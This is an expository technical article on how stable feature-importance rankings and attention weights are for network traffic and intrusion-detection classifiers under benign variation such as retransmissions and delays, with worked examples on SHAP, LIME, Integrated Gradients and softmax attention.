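# Robustness of feature-importance rankings and attention weights to benign variation in network traffic

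## How traffic classifiers are explained

Network traffic classification identifies the activity that produced the data crossing a network. A classifier may identify an application, such as a video call or a file transfer, or it may decide whether the traffic belongs to an attack, in which case it is called an intrusion detector. Machine-learning classifiers are accurate in tests, but they return only a label and a confidence, without reasons. *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification* (Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang, 2025) describes how an operator who must decide whether to block traffic flagged as suspicious cannot tell whether the payload, the headers or the timing led the model to flag it. Researchers have therefore added an explanation layer, which is additional software that takes the model and one of its decisions and indicates which parts of the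 input influenced that decision. For encrypted traffic, this layer is typically SHAP, LIME, a display of attention weights or another kind of feature attribution, according to *Traffic-CBM* (2026).

### From packets to a label

A packet is the unit of data that a network carries. *A Lightweight, Efficient and Explainable-by-Design Convolutional Neural Network for Internet Traffic Classification* (2022) defines a flow as the set of packets with the same source address, source port, destination address, destination port and transport protocol.

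In a hypothetical example, an infected security camera contacts the server that controls it, and they exchange 10 packets, totalling 4,000 bytes, over 0.36 seconds. A program at a monitoring point groups those packets and computes a flow record, a row of statistics that summarises the conversation. The row includes the duration and packet count, as well as the mean packet size (400 bytes), the mean gap between packets (0.04 seconds) and the packet rate (about 28 per second). The classifier receives only this row and returns "attack".

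Now suppose the network loses one 600-byte packet somewhere beyond the monitoring point. The sender waits 0.2 seconds and resends it, so the monitor records both copies. The record now has 11 packets, 4,600 bytes, a duration of 0.56 seconds, a mean size of 418 bytes, a mean gap of 0.056 seconds and a rate just under 20 packets per second. Almost every number in the row has changed, even though the camera and its purpose are the same.

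Real flow records have more features than this one. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, uses 39 features per record from CICIoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from a network of 105 Internet of Things devices under 33 types of attack. Tolay trained a linear model and three tree-based models: a single decision tree, a random forest (which averages many trees) and XGBoost (which adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign records, the tree-based models detected about 97% of the attacks and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of the benign records. The linear model raised false alarms on 31%. Tree ensembles are a common choice for tabular data like this, so an explainer made specifically for trees matters a lot in this field.

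Other models take the sequence of packets as input instead of the flow record. The 2022 convolutional network uses the size and direction of the first 20 packets of a flow. Ponraj and colleagues' classifier uses single bytes. It turns each byte value into a vector of learned numbers, passes the sequence through a transformer (a neural network built around attention layers), pools the result and assigns a class. NetFound, a model that *Talk Like a Packet* (2026) adapts to predict traffic volume, takes payloads and headers together with packet sizes, directions and the intervals between packets. Transformers can also take ordinary flow statistics as input. *Attribution-Driven Explainable Intrusion Detection with Encoder-Based Large Language Models* (2026) writes these statistics out as text and gives them to RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two transformers designed for language.

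An explanation of a traffic classifier can refer only to the model's inputs. If the input is a flow record, the explanation refers to statistics such as duration, which an analyst can usually interpret. For a sequence, it refers to positions, such as the fourth packet or the 43rd byte. A retransmission slightly changes many of the statistics in a flow record, whereas in a sequence it inserts an extra element and shifts every later element one place along. If the model reads only the first 20 packets, the packet that was 20th is then cut off.

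### One record or a whole dataset

An attribution is a signed number that represents how much one feature contributed to one classification, according to a given method. A feature-importance ranking orders the features by the absolute size of their attributions.

A local ranking concerns a single record. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows one for a malicious flow, in which duration and bytes per second push the score towards "attack" and the mean length of the forward packets pushes it away. The paper also includes a sample sentence that an analyst might write in a forensic report based on such a ranking, so the order of the features can become part of a case's written record.

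A global ranking describes a model's behaviour over a dataset and is usually computed by averaging each feature's absolute attributions over many records. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026) does this for a neural-network detector and finds that the rate of failed connections to a service ranks first for denial-of-service attacks. Ponraj and colleagues also explain each class of traffic, a level between the whole dataset and a single record.

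Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature may be important globally but not for an individual record, or the reverse. Averaging also hides changes in individual records. If a delay swaps the top two features in one record and a lost packet makes the opposite swap in another, the global ranking may not change. A stable global ranking is therefore weak evidence that an analyst, who works through alerts one at a time, will see stable explanations.

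### SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients

Three explainers recur in work on intrusion detection. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, ran all three, along with a fourth called DeepLIFT, on a neural network that sorted alerts from a university's security operations centre into important and irrelevant ones. All of them aim at the same bookkeeping:

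score = base value + sum of attributions

The score is the model's output for the record. The base value is its output for a reference, such as the average record. The attributions divide the difference between the score and the base value among the features.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its rule for sharing from game theory. Start from the base value, which is the score one would expect with no feature known. Reveal the features one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in the expected score when its value becomes known. The credit depends on the order, so average it over all possible orders. With M features, and with v(S) for the expected score when only the features in the set S are known, the attribution of feature i is

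φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The attributions then add up to the score exactly. The catch is the number of sets: 39 features have about 550 billion subsets. Versions of SHAP that work for any model, such as Kernel SHAP, evaluate a sample of them and estimate the rest.

TreeSHAP avoids the sampling. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used the branching structure of decision trees to compute the same averages exactly and in reasonable time, so two runs on one record give identical attributions. The result still depends on whether unknown features are filled in from the whole dataset or only from records that resemble this one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two choices agree only when the features are independent, which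 packet rate and duration clearly are not. For XGBoost, TreeSHAP values add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of an attack, not in probability. Tolay's first check of the sum was invalid because it used probabilities; a second check in log-odds found errors of a few millionths. On his machine, 5,000 explanations took 1.5 seconds for XGBoost and 701 seconds for the random forest, and a robustness test requires explanations for every altered record as well as for the originals.

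LIME, as described by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple linear model around the record being explained. It makes many altered copies of the record, runs the classifier on each, and gives less weight to copies further from the original. It then fits the linear model to the weighted results, with a cap on the number of features, and uses the coefficients as the attributions. LIME works with any kind of classifier because it needs only the outputs. The additivity formula holds only loosely for LIME. Lundberg and Lee showed that its weighting and penalty, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not recover the Shapley values, so the sum of the attributions can differ from the model's actual score.

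Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a model with gradients, which means a neural network and not a decision tree. The user picks a baseline input r, for instance a record of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from r to the record x, measures along the way how sensitive the output F is to each feature, and multiplies the accumulated sensitivity by the distance that the feature has travelled:

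IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(r + α(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ dα

These attributions add up to F(x) − F(r), so the base value is the model's output at the baseline. A program approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 evaluations of the network. Researchers have applied the method, for example, to language models that take flow statistics as text. In these models, the largest attributions went to flow duration, packet rates and the intervals between packets, all of which a retransmission alters.

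### Attention weights

Transformers offer another kind of explanation through their attention weights, which the model computes as it runs, so no separate explainer is needed. In the form that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) made standard, an attention layer compares each element of a sequence with the others, converts the comparisons into non-negative weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to combine the elements' contents. When plotted over the packets of a flow, the weights appear to show which packets mattered to the model's output.

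Some papers treat attention weights as explanations. *Attention Augmented GNN RNN-Attention Models for Advanced Cybersecurity Intrusion Detection* (2025) says security analysts can use the weights to see which features and time periods the model treats as most suspicious, and suggests that a system could raise alerts only when attention passes a threshold. *Traffic-MoE* (2026) averaged its model's attention over whole test sets and found nearly the same pattern for very different categories of traffic, which it attributes to the structure that all network protocols share. If a weight is high for every class, an analyst cannot use it by itself to explain why a particular flow received its label.

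Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights in language tasks often did not correlate with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* replied that such substitute weights perform less reliably than the learned ones, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022). Either way, attention weights are not attributions, because they have no sign and do not add up to the model's score.

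### The same class with a different explanation

Let x be the record of a conversation and x′ the record of the same conversation after a benign variation, meaning a change that ordinary network or measurement conditions could cause and that does not change the true class. The classifier assigns both records to the correct class with nearly the same confidence, but the explanations differ enough to change what a person or a program would do with them.

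With the camera's two records, and a detector that has only three features, the attributions might run as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Original record | Record with the retransmission |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Duration | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| Packet rate | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Mean packet size | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Score (log-odds of attack) | +1.3 | +1.3 |

Both columns end at 1.3, a confidence of about 79%, and additivity holds in both. But a dashboard that displays the top feature would show duration in one case and packet rate in the other.

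A prediction-preserving perturbation is a test change that leaves the class and the approximate confidence the same. Tolay accepts a change only if the class is the same and the model's confidence in "attack" moves by no more than 0.05. He does not require the class to be correct, but that condition is worth adding, because a model that is wrong about both records has a different and larger problem. Explanation stability is how little the explanation changes under such perturbations, provided that they represent benign variation. It differs from faithfulness, which is how well the explanation reflects what the model relies on. An explainer that printed the same ranking for every record would be perfectly stable but useless. Some change in the explanation is even appropriate, since the second conversation did last longer.

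Attackers can cause the same outcome deliberately. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which deliberate manipulation produced arbitrary attributions with negligible change in the prediction. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), an attack on security classifiers mostly failed to change XGBoost's decisions but still shifted its TreeSHAP attributions substantially. Attackers search for the most damaging change, whereas ordinary variation such as a retransmission isn't chosen for its effect. These results therefore show how far an explanation can shift, but don't measure how often ordinary traffic shifts it.

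Drift is slower. Over months, the mix of devices, applications and attacks changes, and traffic comes to differ from the model's training data, which Ribeiro and colleagues discuss as dataset shift. Accuracy may well fall, and if engineers retrain the model, its explanations will change because the model has. Differences between January's rankings and June's therefore have several causes. The problem of benign variation, by contrast, concerns one fixed model and two versions of the same conversation.

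Explanation methods can also give different results for the same unmodified record. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a model returns the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley rule gives half to each, and both calculations are correct. The differences are large on real models. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Comparing a SHAP explanation of x with a LIME explanation of x′ will therefore mostly measure the difference between the methods.

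Poor repeatability is the easiest of these to mistake for instability. An explainer that draws random samples can rank features differently each time it runs on the same record. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME was fairly robust to this noise because it weights samples by distance, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in the procedure. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), which studies event logs rather than network traffic, found that LIME's stability fell as the logs grew longer, clearly for a neural network (a correlation of −0.66) and only slightly for XGBoost (−0.16). TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, so any difference between its rankings for x and x′ comes from the change in the record. With LIME or Kernel SHAP, a tester first has to run the explainer several times on the unaltered record to see how much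 the ranking varies. Only a change beyond that range can be attributed to the retransmission.

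## Why a feature ranking can change when the classification does not

A classification changes only when the score crosses a threshold, but a ranking changes whenever one attribution overtakes another, which usually takes a much smaller change. In an invented example, a detector classifies a flow as an attack because its score, in log-odds, is above 0. The base value is 0. Rate is the number of packets per second, IAT (inter-arrival time) is the average time between packets, and Std, Min and Max are the standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the packet sizes.

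| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Rate | 0.30 |
| IAT | 0.28 |
| Total size | 0.12 |
| Std | 0.11 |
| Min | 0.03 |
| Max | 0.02 |
| Score | 0.86 |

### The gap between features and the margin of the class

A variation has to lower the score by 0.86 before the detector reclassifies this flow as benign, but Rate and IAT swap ranks after their attributions shift by only 0.02 relative to each other, a change 43 times smaller. Suppose a delay cuts Rate's attribution by 10%, to 0.27, and IAT's by 2%, to about 0.274. IAT now ranks first, while the score has fallen to about 0.82 and the detector's confidence has dropped from 70.3% to 69.5%, a change few analysts would notice.

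The attributions only have to add up to the score, so five of the six could take any values and the sixth could still make up the total. A stable score is therefore weak evidence that the attributions are stable.

Some parts of the ranking are less likely to change than others. IAT is 0.16 ahead of Total size, so Rate and IAT will probably remain the top two even if their order changes. Total size and Std are only 0.01 apart. A dashboard that shows ranks without values hides these gaps, since "Rate first, IAT second" looks the same whether the attributions are 0.30 and 0.28 or 0.50 and 0.08. The gaps are usually smaller when a record has more features. If a record has 39 features and its largest attribution is 0.30, the 38 gaps between neighbours average at most 0.008.

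Two features with similar attributions can easily swap ranks, but whether they do depends on how strongly their attributions respond to the change in traffic. In a linear model whose features SHAP treats as independent, the attribution of feature i is its weight times its difference from its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), so a change in the feature produces a proportional change in the attribution. In decision trees and neural networks, a small change in a feature can change the attributions much more sharply.

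### Steps in trees

A decision tree compares a feature with a threshold and takes one of two branches. Its output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. TreeSHAP attributions jump too, because they depend on the record only through the outcomes of those comparisons.

In an example ensemble of two trees, the first adds 0.4 to the score if Rate exceeds 100 packets per second and 0.1 otherwise. The second adds 0.1 if IAT is below 10 milliseconds and 0.4 otherwise. The background data, which the explainer uses as its reference, splits evenly between the two branches of each tree, so each tree averages 0.25 and the base value is 0.5. Since each tree uses only one feature, that feature's attribution is the tree's output minus 0.25.

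| | 101 packets/s, 9.9 ms | 99 packets/s, 10.1 ms |
|---|---|---|
| First tree | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second tree | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution of Rate | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Attribution of IAT | −0.15 | +0.15 |

A flow of 1,000 packets moves from the left column to the right if it takes 10.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The score stays the same, but both attributions change sign. The two features have equal absolute attributions in both columns. But if the other trees of a larger ensemble added 0.20 to each attribution, Rate would rank first before the delay, with 0.35 against 0.05, and second after it, with 0.05 against 0.35.

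The exact cancellation is contrived, but partial cancellation is plausible in XGBoost because its later trees correct the earlier ones. Tolay's XGBoost model also has many thresholds to cross, with up to 255 in each of its 300 trees (maximum depth 8), or 76,500 in all. A random forest averages its trees, so in Tolay's 150-tree forest, crossing a threshold in one tree changes an attribution by only 1/150 as much as it would in that tree alone. This may help explain why the forest's top features changed less than XGBoost's in his stability experiment.

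Steps in a model's score also make the ranking depend on what an explainer measures. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Subasi, Cree and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy detector. Its score is 0.1 times a measure of recent attacks, plus 0.9 if traffic density exceeds 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Traffic density ranks first if the explainer compares coefficients, but recent attacks rank first if it compares slopes, because the slope for traffic density is zero everywhere except at the threshold.

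LIME can give either answer on such a model. If it samples a narrow neighbourhood around a record with a density of 5, no sample crosses the threshold, so density gets a coefficient near zero. Around a record with a density of 6.9, many samples cross it and the coefficient is large. The toy detector gives both records the same score, so the ranking changes while the class and confidence stay the same.

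### Redundant features

Flow statistics overlap heavily. Rate is roughly the inverse of inter-arrival time (IAT), and total size is the packet count times the mean size. In a 5G traffic dataset, Subasi and colleagues found that 15 of 91 features had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature. In the UDPLag part of CIC-DDoS2019, a denial-of-service dataset, 30 of 77 features were correlated this strongly with another.

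When two features carry the same information, the training data cannot determine how a model should divide its reliance between them. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training record, a linear model with weights 0.6 and 0 gives the same scores as one with 0.3 and 0.3 or with 0 and 0.6. The division then depends on accidents of training, such as the random seed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how this happens in boosted trees. Whichever feature the first tree happens to select accounts for the signal that the two share, which leaves less for the other to explain in later trees. In the paper's idealised model, the ratio of the two importances is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.9 the first feature appears about five times as important as the second. The paper adds a correction factor for real models, which lowers the ratio. Random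 forests divide importance more evenly between the two features.

Their central theorem follows from the fact that two equally good models can rank a pair of features in opposite orders. A ranking of that pair must then either change between the models or be wrong about one of them. The only alternative is to declare a tie, which leaves the ranking incomplete. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable feature importances after retraining with different seeds.

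Subasi and colleagues saw the same effect in intrusion detection when they retrained a small neural network on UDPLag with a different batch size, train-test split or optimisation routine. The top features changed, although the standard performance measures changed by no more than 0.1%. On the 5G data, however, the same two features ranked highest in the decision trees for every seed tested.

These results concern retrained models, whereas a retransmitted packet reaches a model that is already trained. How that model divides its reliance among features is fixed, but the credit each feature gets can still change. This can happen when a variation breaks the usual relationship between two features. For example, a small retransmitted packet raises the total size of a flow but lowers its mean packet size, even if the two rise together in most of the training data. It can also happen when correlated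 features cross thresholds in different trees, as Rate and IAT do in the two-tree example. Because both carry the same signal, trees that use one can offset trees that use the other, so the score stays almost the same while credit moves between the features.

An ablation by Tolay indicates how redundant the features in a real dataset can be. In his XGBoost model of CICIoT2023, the importance values that XGBoost computes from each feature's splits were heavily concentrated on a feature named "Number", whose median is 10 in benign records and 100 in attacks. He removed the feature and retrained the model on the same 5 million records. F1 (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) fell by 0.000023, from 0.985597 to 0.985574, on the test set with the natural mix of traffic, and by 0.000028 on the balanced test set. For a single decision tree, F1 fell by 0.00045 on the natural set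 and rose by 0.00026 on the balanced one.

Other features evidently replaced "Number" almost completely. They contained the information needed to do so. "Number" scored 0.94, IAT 0.79 and Rate 0.78 on a scale from 0, where the values for benign and attack traffic have identical distributions, to 1, where they don't overlap.

The ablation shows that several features can support the same classification, which is the condition under which importance can shift between them. It also shows that a high native importance doesn't make a feature indispensable. It doesn't show that attributions for individual records are unstable, because Tolay did not compare them before and after the removal, and even that comparison would have been between two different models. Nearly equal F1 scores don't guarantee that the two models classify the same records correctly.

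Correlation alone is a poor guide to whether one feature can replace another. In *I Choose You*, Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) constructed an example with two highly correlated inputs, one linear and one exponential, and a target equal to their sum. A linear regression on both inputs had no error. Its mean squared error was 0.53 with only the linear input and 69.8 with only the exponential one.

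Dietz and colleagues mainly tested whether SHAP and LIME rank the same five features highest. On artificial data with duplicated features, the two methods agreed most after the researchers grouped the copies and kept one from each group. On three intrusion datasets, reducing the features to ten improved agreement only modestly and sometimes worsened it. Redundant features therefore contribute to inconsistent explanations but probably don't account for all of them.

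### Curvature in neural networks

Many explainers for neural networks use the gradient, which is the list of the score's slopes with respect to each feature. If a variation changes the record x by a small amount δ, then to a first approximation

change in score ≈ ∇S(x) · δ

change in gradient ≈ H δ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the score curves. The first quantity can be zero while the second is large. This happens when δ runs along a surface on which the score is constant but the slopes are not.

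The product of two features, S = x₁x₂, is a simple example. At (1.1, 1.0) the score is 1.1 and the gradient is (1.0, 1.1), so the second feature ranks first. At (1.0, 1.1) the score is still 1.1, but the gradient is (1.1, 1.0), so the first feature ranks first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each feature 0.55 at both points, because it multiplies a feature's average slope by its value. Between the two points, the first feature's average slope rises from 0.50 to 0.55 while its value falls from 1.1 to 1.0, so the product stays the same. The reverse happens for the second feature. On other functions the attributions can change, although averaging usually reduces the effect of local changes in the gradient.

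Early demonstrations of fragile explanations used images. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to an image that kept the predicted label but altered the map of important pixels. They tested simple gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on 512 correctly classified images. All three methods were vulnerable, though Integrated Gradients was the least so. Random noise, which is closer to benign variation than deliberately chosen changes are, also had a large effect. At one noise level, the original and altered images shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels.

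That figure doesn't apply directly to network traffic. The noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, which suggests that much of the change was among nearby pixels. The worst-case change in importance also grows with the number of input dimensions, according to Ghorbani and colleagues' analysis, and the smaller CIFAR-10 images were more robust in their tests. A flow record with 39 features has far fewer dimensions than either kind of image.

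Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, extended the question to LIME and SHAP. On artificial data with two features, both explainers gave stable attributions for a linear classifier, but for a neural network the attributions varied considerably between neighbouring points. A barely visible change to a photograph of a dog moved a network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient maps looked very different. They had found that change by searching for the worst case, but random noise on images of handwritten digits also altered the explanations.

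Researchers then worked out the geometry. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, considered two inputs p and p₀ with the same score and proved, for networks with smooth units, that

change in normalised gradient ≤ |λ| × d(p, p₀)

where λ is the largest curvature of the equal-score surface near the inputs and d is the distance between them along that surface. The distance along a folded surface can be much longer than the straight line, so two nearly identical inputs can have very different gradients. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Their equal-score surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at a kink, much as a tree's attributions jump at a threshold. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced these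 units with smooth ones when computing the explanation, which reduced the effect of manipulation.

Later work moved the smoothing into training. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combined smooth units with penalties on large weights and on the Hessian, and the resulting network's gradient maps stayed roughly constant under small perturbations. Another approach averages over noisy copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved a limit on how fast these explanations can change, for the gradient method SmoothGrad and for a continuous variant of LIME. The limit rises with the steepness of the model's slopes and falls as the noise gets wider.

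### Changes that come from the model and changes that come from the explainer

Curvature is a property of the model, not of the explanation method. Ghorbani and colleagues say of their own results that the gradient method correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that the network itself is fragile. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) supports this with a proof that if a model's output is likely to vary smoothly around its inputs, several explainers, including SHAP, are guaranteed a degree of robustness.

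The steps in a tree's output also come from the model, but the explainer affects how they appear in the attributions. In the two-tree example, the values of 0.15 and −0.15 assume that Rate and IAT can vary separately. If the explainer instead fills in an unknown feature only from similar records, a Rate of 101 implies an IAT of about 9.9 milliseconds, so the expected score is 0.5, the same as the base value. Both attributions are then zero, before and after the delay, because they measure how much knowing each feature changes the expected score rather than which branches the trees took.

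When features are redundant, training determines how much the model relies on each one, but the credit each receives also depends on how the explainer fills in values for features it treats as unknown. If a model uses only Rate, an explainer that draws these values from the whole dataset gives IAT no credit. One that draws them from similar records splits the credit equally between Rate and IAT when each feature determines the other. A tester who changes this rule between two runs can therefore change the ranking even if the model and the traffic stay the same.

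Sampling noise comes from the explainer alone, and *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because of it. Fixing the random seed makes repeated runs on one record identical, but it doesn't remove the effect of the neighbourhood's width, which caused the difference between densities of 5 and 6.9 in the toy detector. The small gap between Rate and IAT in the example flow matters only once someone converts the attributions into ranks.

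Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains, and concluded that the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer debugging the two trees needs to see the reversal because it reveals thresholds at 100 packets per second and 10 milliseconds. The reversal doesn't help an analyst who wants to know why the flow looks like an attack, because 0.2 seconds of delay is unrelated to what the flow was for.

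## Why attention weights can change when the classification does not

A model computes its attention weights as an intermediate step in classification. Later steps can turn different weights into the same class, so a stable classification does not guarantee stable weights.

### From scores to weights

An attention layer gives each packet i a score sᵢ by comparing the packet's key vector with a query vector. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

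aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The layer's output is the weighted sum Σ aᵢvᵢ, where the value vector vᵢ holds the content that packet i contributes. Differentiating the softmax gives the effect of a small change in packet j's score on packet i's weight:

∂aᵢ/∂sⱼ = aᵢ(δᵢⱼ − aⱼ)

Here δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same packet and 0 otherwise. Raising a packet's score increases its weight at the rate aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) and reduces the weight of every other packet. The rate peaks at 0.25, when the weight is 0.5, and is close to zero when the weight is near 0 or 1.

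Three packets with scores of 20, 19 and 0 have weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0000000015. Since 0.73 × 0.27 is about 0.20, adding 0.1 to the first score moves roughly 0.02 of weight from the second packet to the first. If a delay changes the first two scores to 19 and 20, each score moves by about 5%, but the two weights swap. A display that highlights the most heavily weighted packet then highlights the second packet instead of the first.

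If the first two packets have the same value vector v, swapping their weights doesn't change the layer's output, because 0.73v + 0.27v and 0.27v + 0.73v are the same vector and the third packet's share is the same in both cases. Everything computed from that output, including the class and the confidence, also stays the same. Exact equality is unlikely in practice, but two full-size packets in the middle of one file transfer could plausibly have very similar value vectors.

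### Different weights with the same output

More generally, if the weights change by Δaᵢ and the value vectors stay fixed, the output stays the same when

Σ Δaᵢvᵢ ≈ 0

Identical value vectors are the simplest way to meet this condition, but there are others. For example, if the second packet's value vector lies halfway between those of the first and third, reducing the second packet's weight by 0.2 and adding 0.1 to each of the other two leaves the layer's output unchanged.

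The condition gets easier to meet as the sequence gets longer. With n packets there are n weights, which must sum to one, so n − 1 of them can vary freely. Keeping an output of d numbers constant removes at most d of those degrees of freedom. A layer that combines 20 packets into 10 numbers therefore has at least nine independent ways to change its weights without changing its output. If the classifier then reduces the output to a single linear score, only that score has to stay constant, and there are at least 18 independent ways to change the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, point to film reviews with an average of 179 tokens (the words and other units that a language model reads), all of which feed into one score. For a review of that length, there are at least 177 independent ways to change the weights without changing the score.

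Real variation in traffic usually changes the value vectors too, which adds the term Σ a′ᵢΔvᵢ to the change in the output, where a′ᵢ are the new weights. This term can offset Σ Δaᵢvᵢ, the term due to the change in weights. A transformer also has several attention heads, each with its own weights, and adds their outputs to a copy of the input that bypasses the layer. One head's weights can therefore change a lot while the total barely changes.

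A retransmission also changes the number of weights. Suppose the network resends the first packet in the example and the copy gets the same score. The scores are then 20, 20, 19 and 0, and the weights become 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 and almost nothing. The original packet loses over 40% of its weight only because it now shares weight with a duplicate. If the first two packets had the same value vector v before the retransmission, the output is still practically v.

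### Sudden jumps in focused attention

Sharply focused attention changes little when the scores change slightly, because the derivative is close to zero when a weight is close to 1, but larger changes can move nearly all the weight to another packet. Multiplying the scores in the example by ten, to 200, 190 and 0, gives the first packet 99.995% of the weight. Lowering the first score by 1% and raising the second by 1% leaves the first packet with 99.8%. Changing them by 5% in the same directions gives scores of 190 and 199.5, and the second packet then has practically all the weight.

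In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) prove that in the limit of fully focused attention, very small noise in the queries and keys has no effect on the layer's output. Noise large enough to reverse the order of the top two scores makes attention switch to another token. They call this switch "circuit collapse". They then added random noise to the lengths of these vectors in a small transformer trained to do addition. At a noise level of 11%, 1% of the sharply focused attention distributions jumped to another token. Two variants of the model reached the same rate at noise levels of 7.5% and 5.5%.

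So jumps were uncommon in that experiment, and the noise entered inside the model rather than through its input. The 1% also counts all jumps, whether or not the model's answer changed. A jump replaces nearly all of the head's output, so the class will probably stay the same only if the old and new packets have similar value vectors or the rest of the network compensates.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) analyzes an extreme case of this problem, a single attention layer with very large input vectors, where each token attends to one other token, chosen effectively at random. The output's stability is then that of an ordinary linear layer multiplied by the probability that the noisy input leads to the same choice.

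Some heads in a trained model are closer to such a jump than others. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the most heavily weighted token can change only if another token's score overtakes it. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this fact to prove, for some inputs, that no perturbation below a given size can change the top token. They tested the method on two heads of the language model GPT-2 small that earlier research had assigned the same role, detecting a repeated name. When every number in the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) could change by up to 0.0005, the proof succeeded on all 60 test sentences for one head and on only one sentence for the other. At 0.001, it succeeded on 95% of the sentences for the first head and none for the second.

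Because the method uses conservative bounds, a proof can fail even when attention doesn't move. The weaker head also picked out the repeated name in only 36 of the 60 unaltered sentences. Even so, a steady attention map from one head is poor evidence that the head next to it is steady too.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, language-processing researchers debated whether attention weights can explain a classification if they can change without changing it. Jain and Wallace worked mainly with an attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. Their tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital notes.

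"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) first compared attention weights with two other measures of importance, using a rank correlation (Kendall's τ). On film reviews, the correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. On a task that separated baseball posts from hockey posts, both were around 0.1. When a network that handles each word separately replaced the recurrent one, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into every position before attention is applied, so the weight at the position of a word such as "waste" is not a weight on that word alone. The same concern applies to traffic transformers, where every layer after the first receives positions that already contain information about other packets.

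Next, they held the input and the rest of the model fixed and altered the attention weights directly. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and the output often hardly changed. For one negative film review, the median change was 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). In the same review, this moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. The hospital notes of diabetic patients were an exception, because a few words were decisive there and altering the weights did change the prediction.

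Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlations convincing but objected to the substitute weights, which Jain and Wallace had inserted by hand, separately for each text. A trained model computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the network, so there may be no model that would produce all the substitutes. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one, and they ran four tests.

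| Test | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Trained the model with all attention weights fixed at the same value | F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset |
| Random seeds | Trained eight models that differed only in their random seed | Weights stayed similar on short review sentences and varied widely on notes of patients without diabetes |
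| Guided model | Imposed fixed weights on a simpler network that reads each word in isolation | On film reviews, F1 was 0.905 with the trained weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with adversarial ones |
| Trained adversary | Trained a complete model to imitate the original's predictions with different weights | Very different weights were still possible, but less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found |

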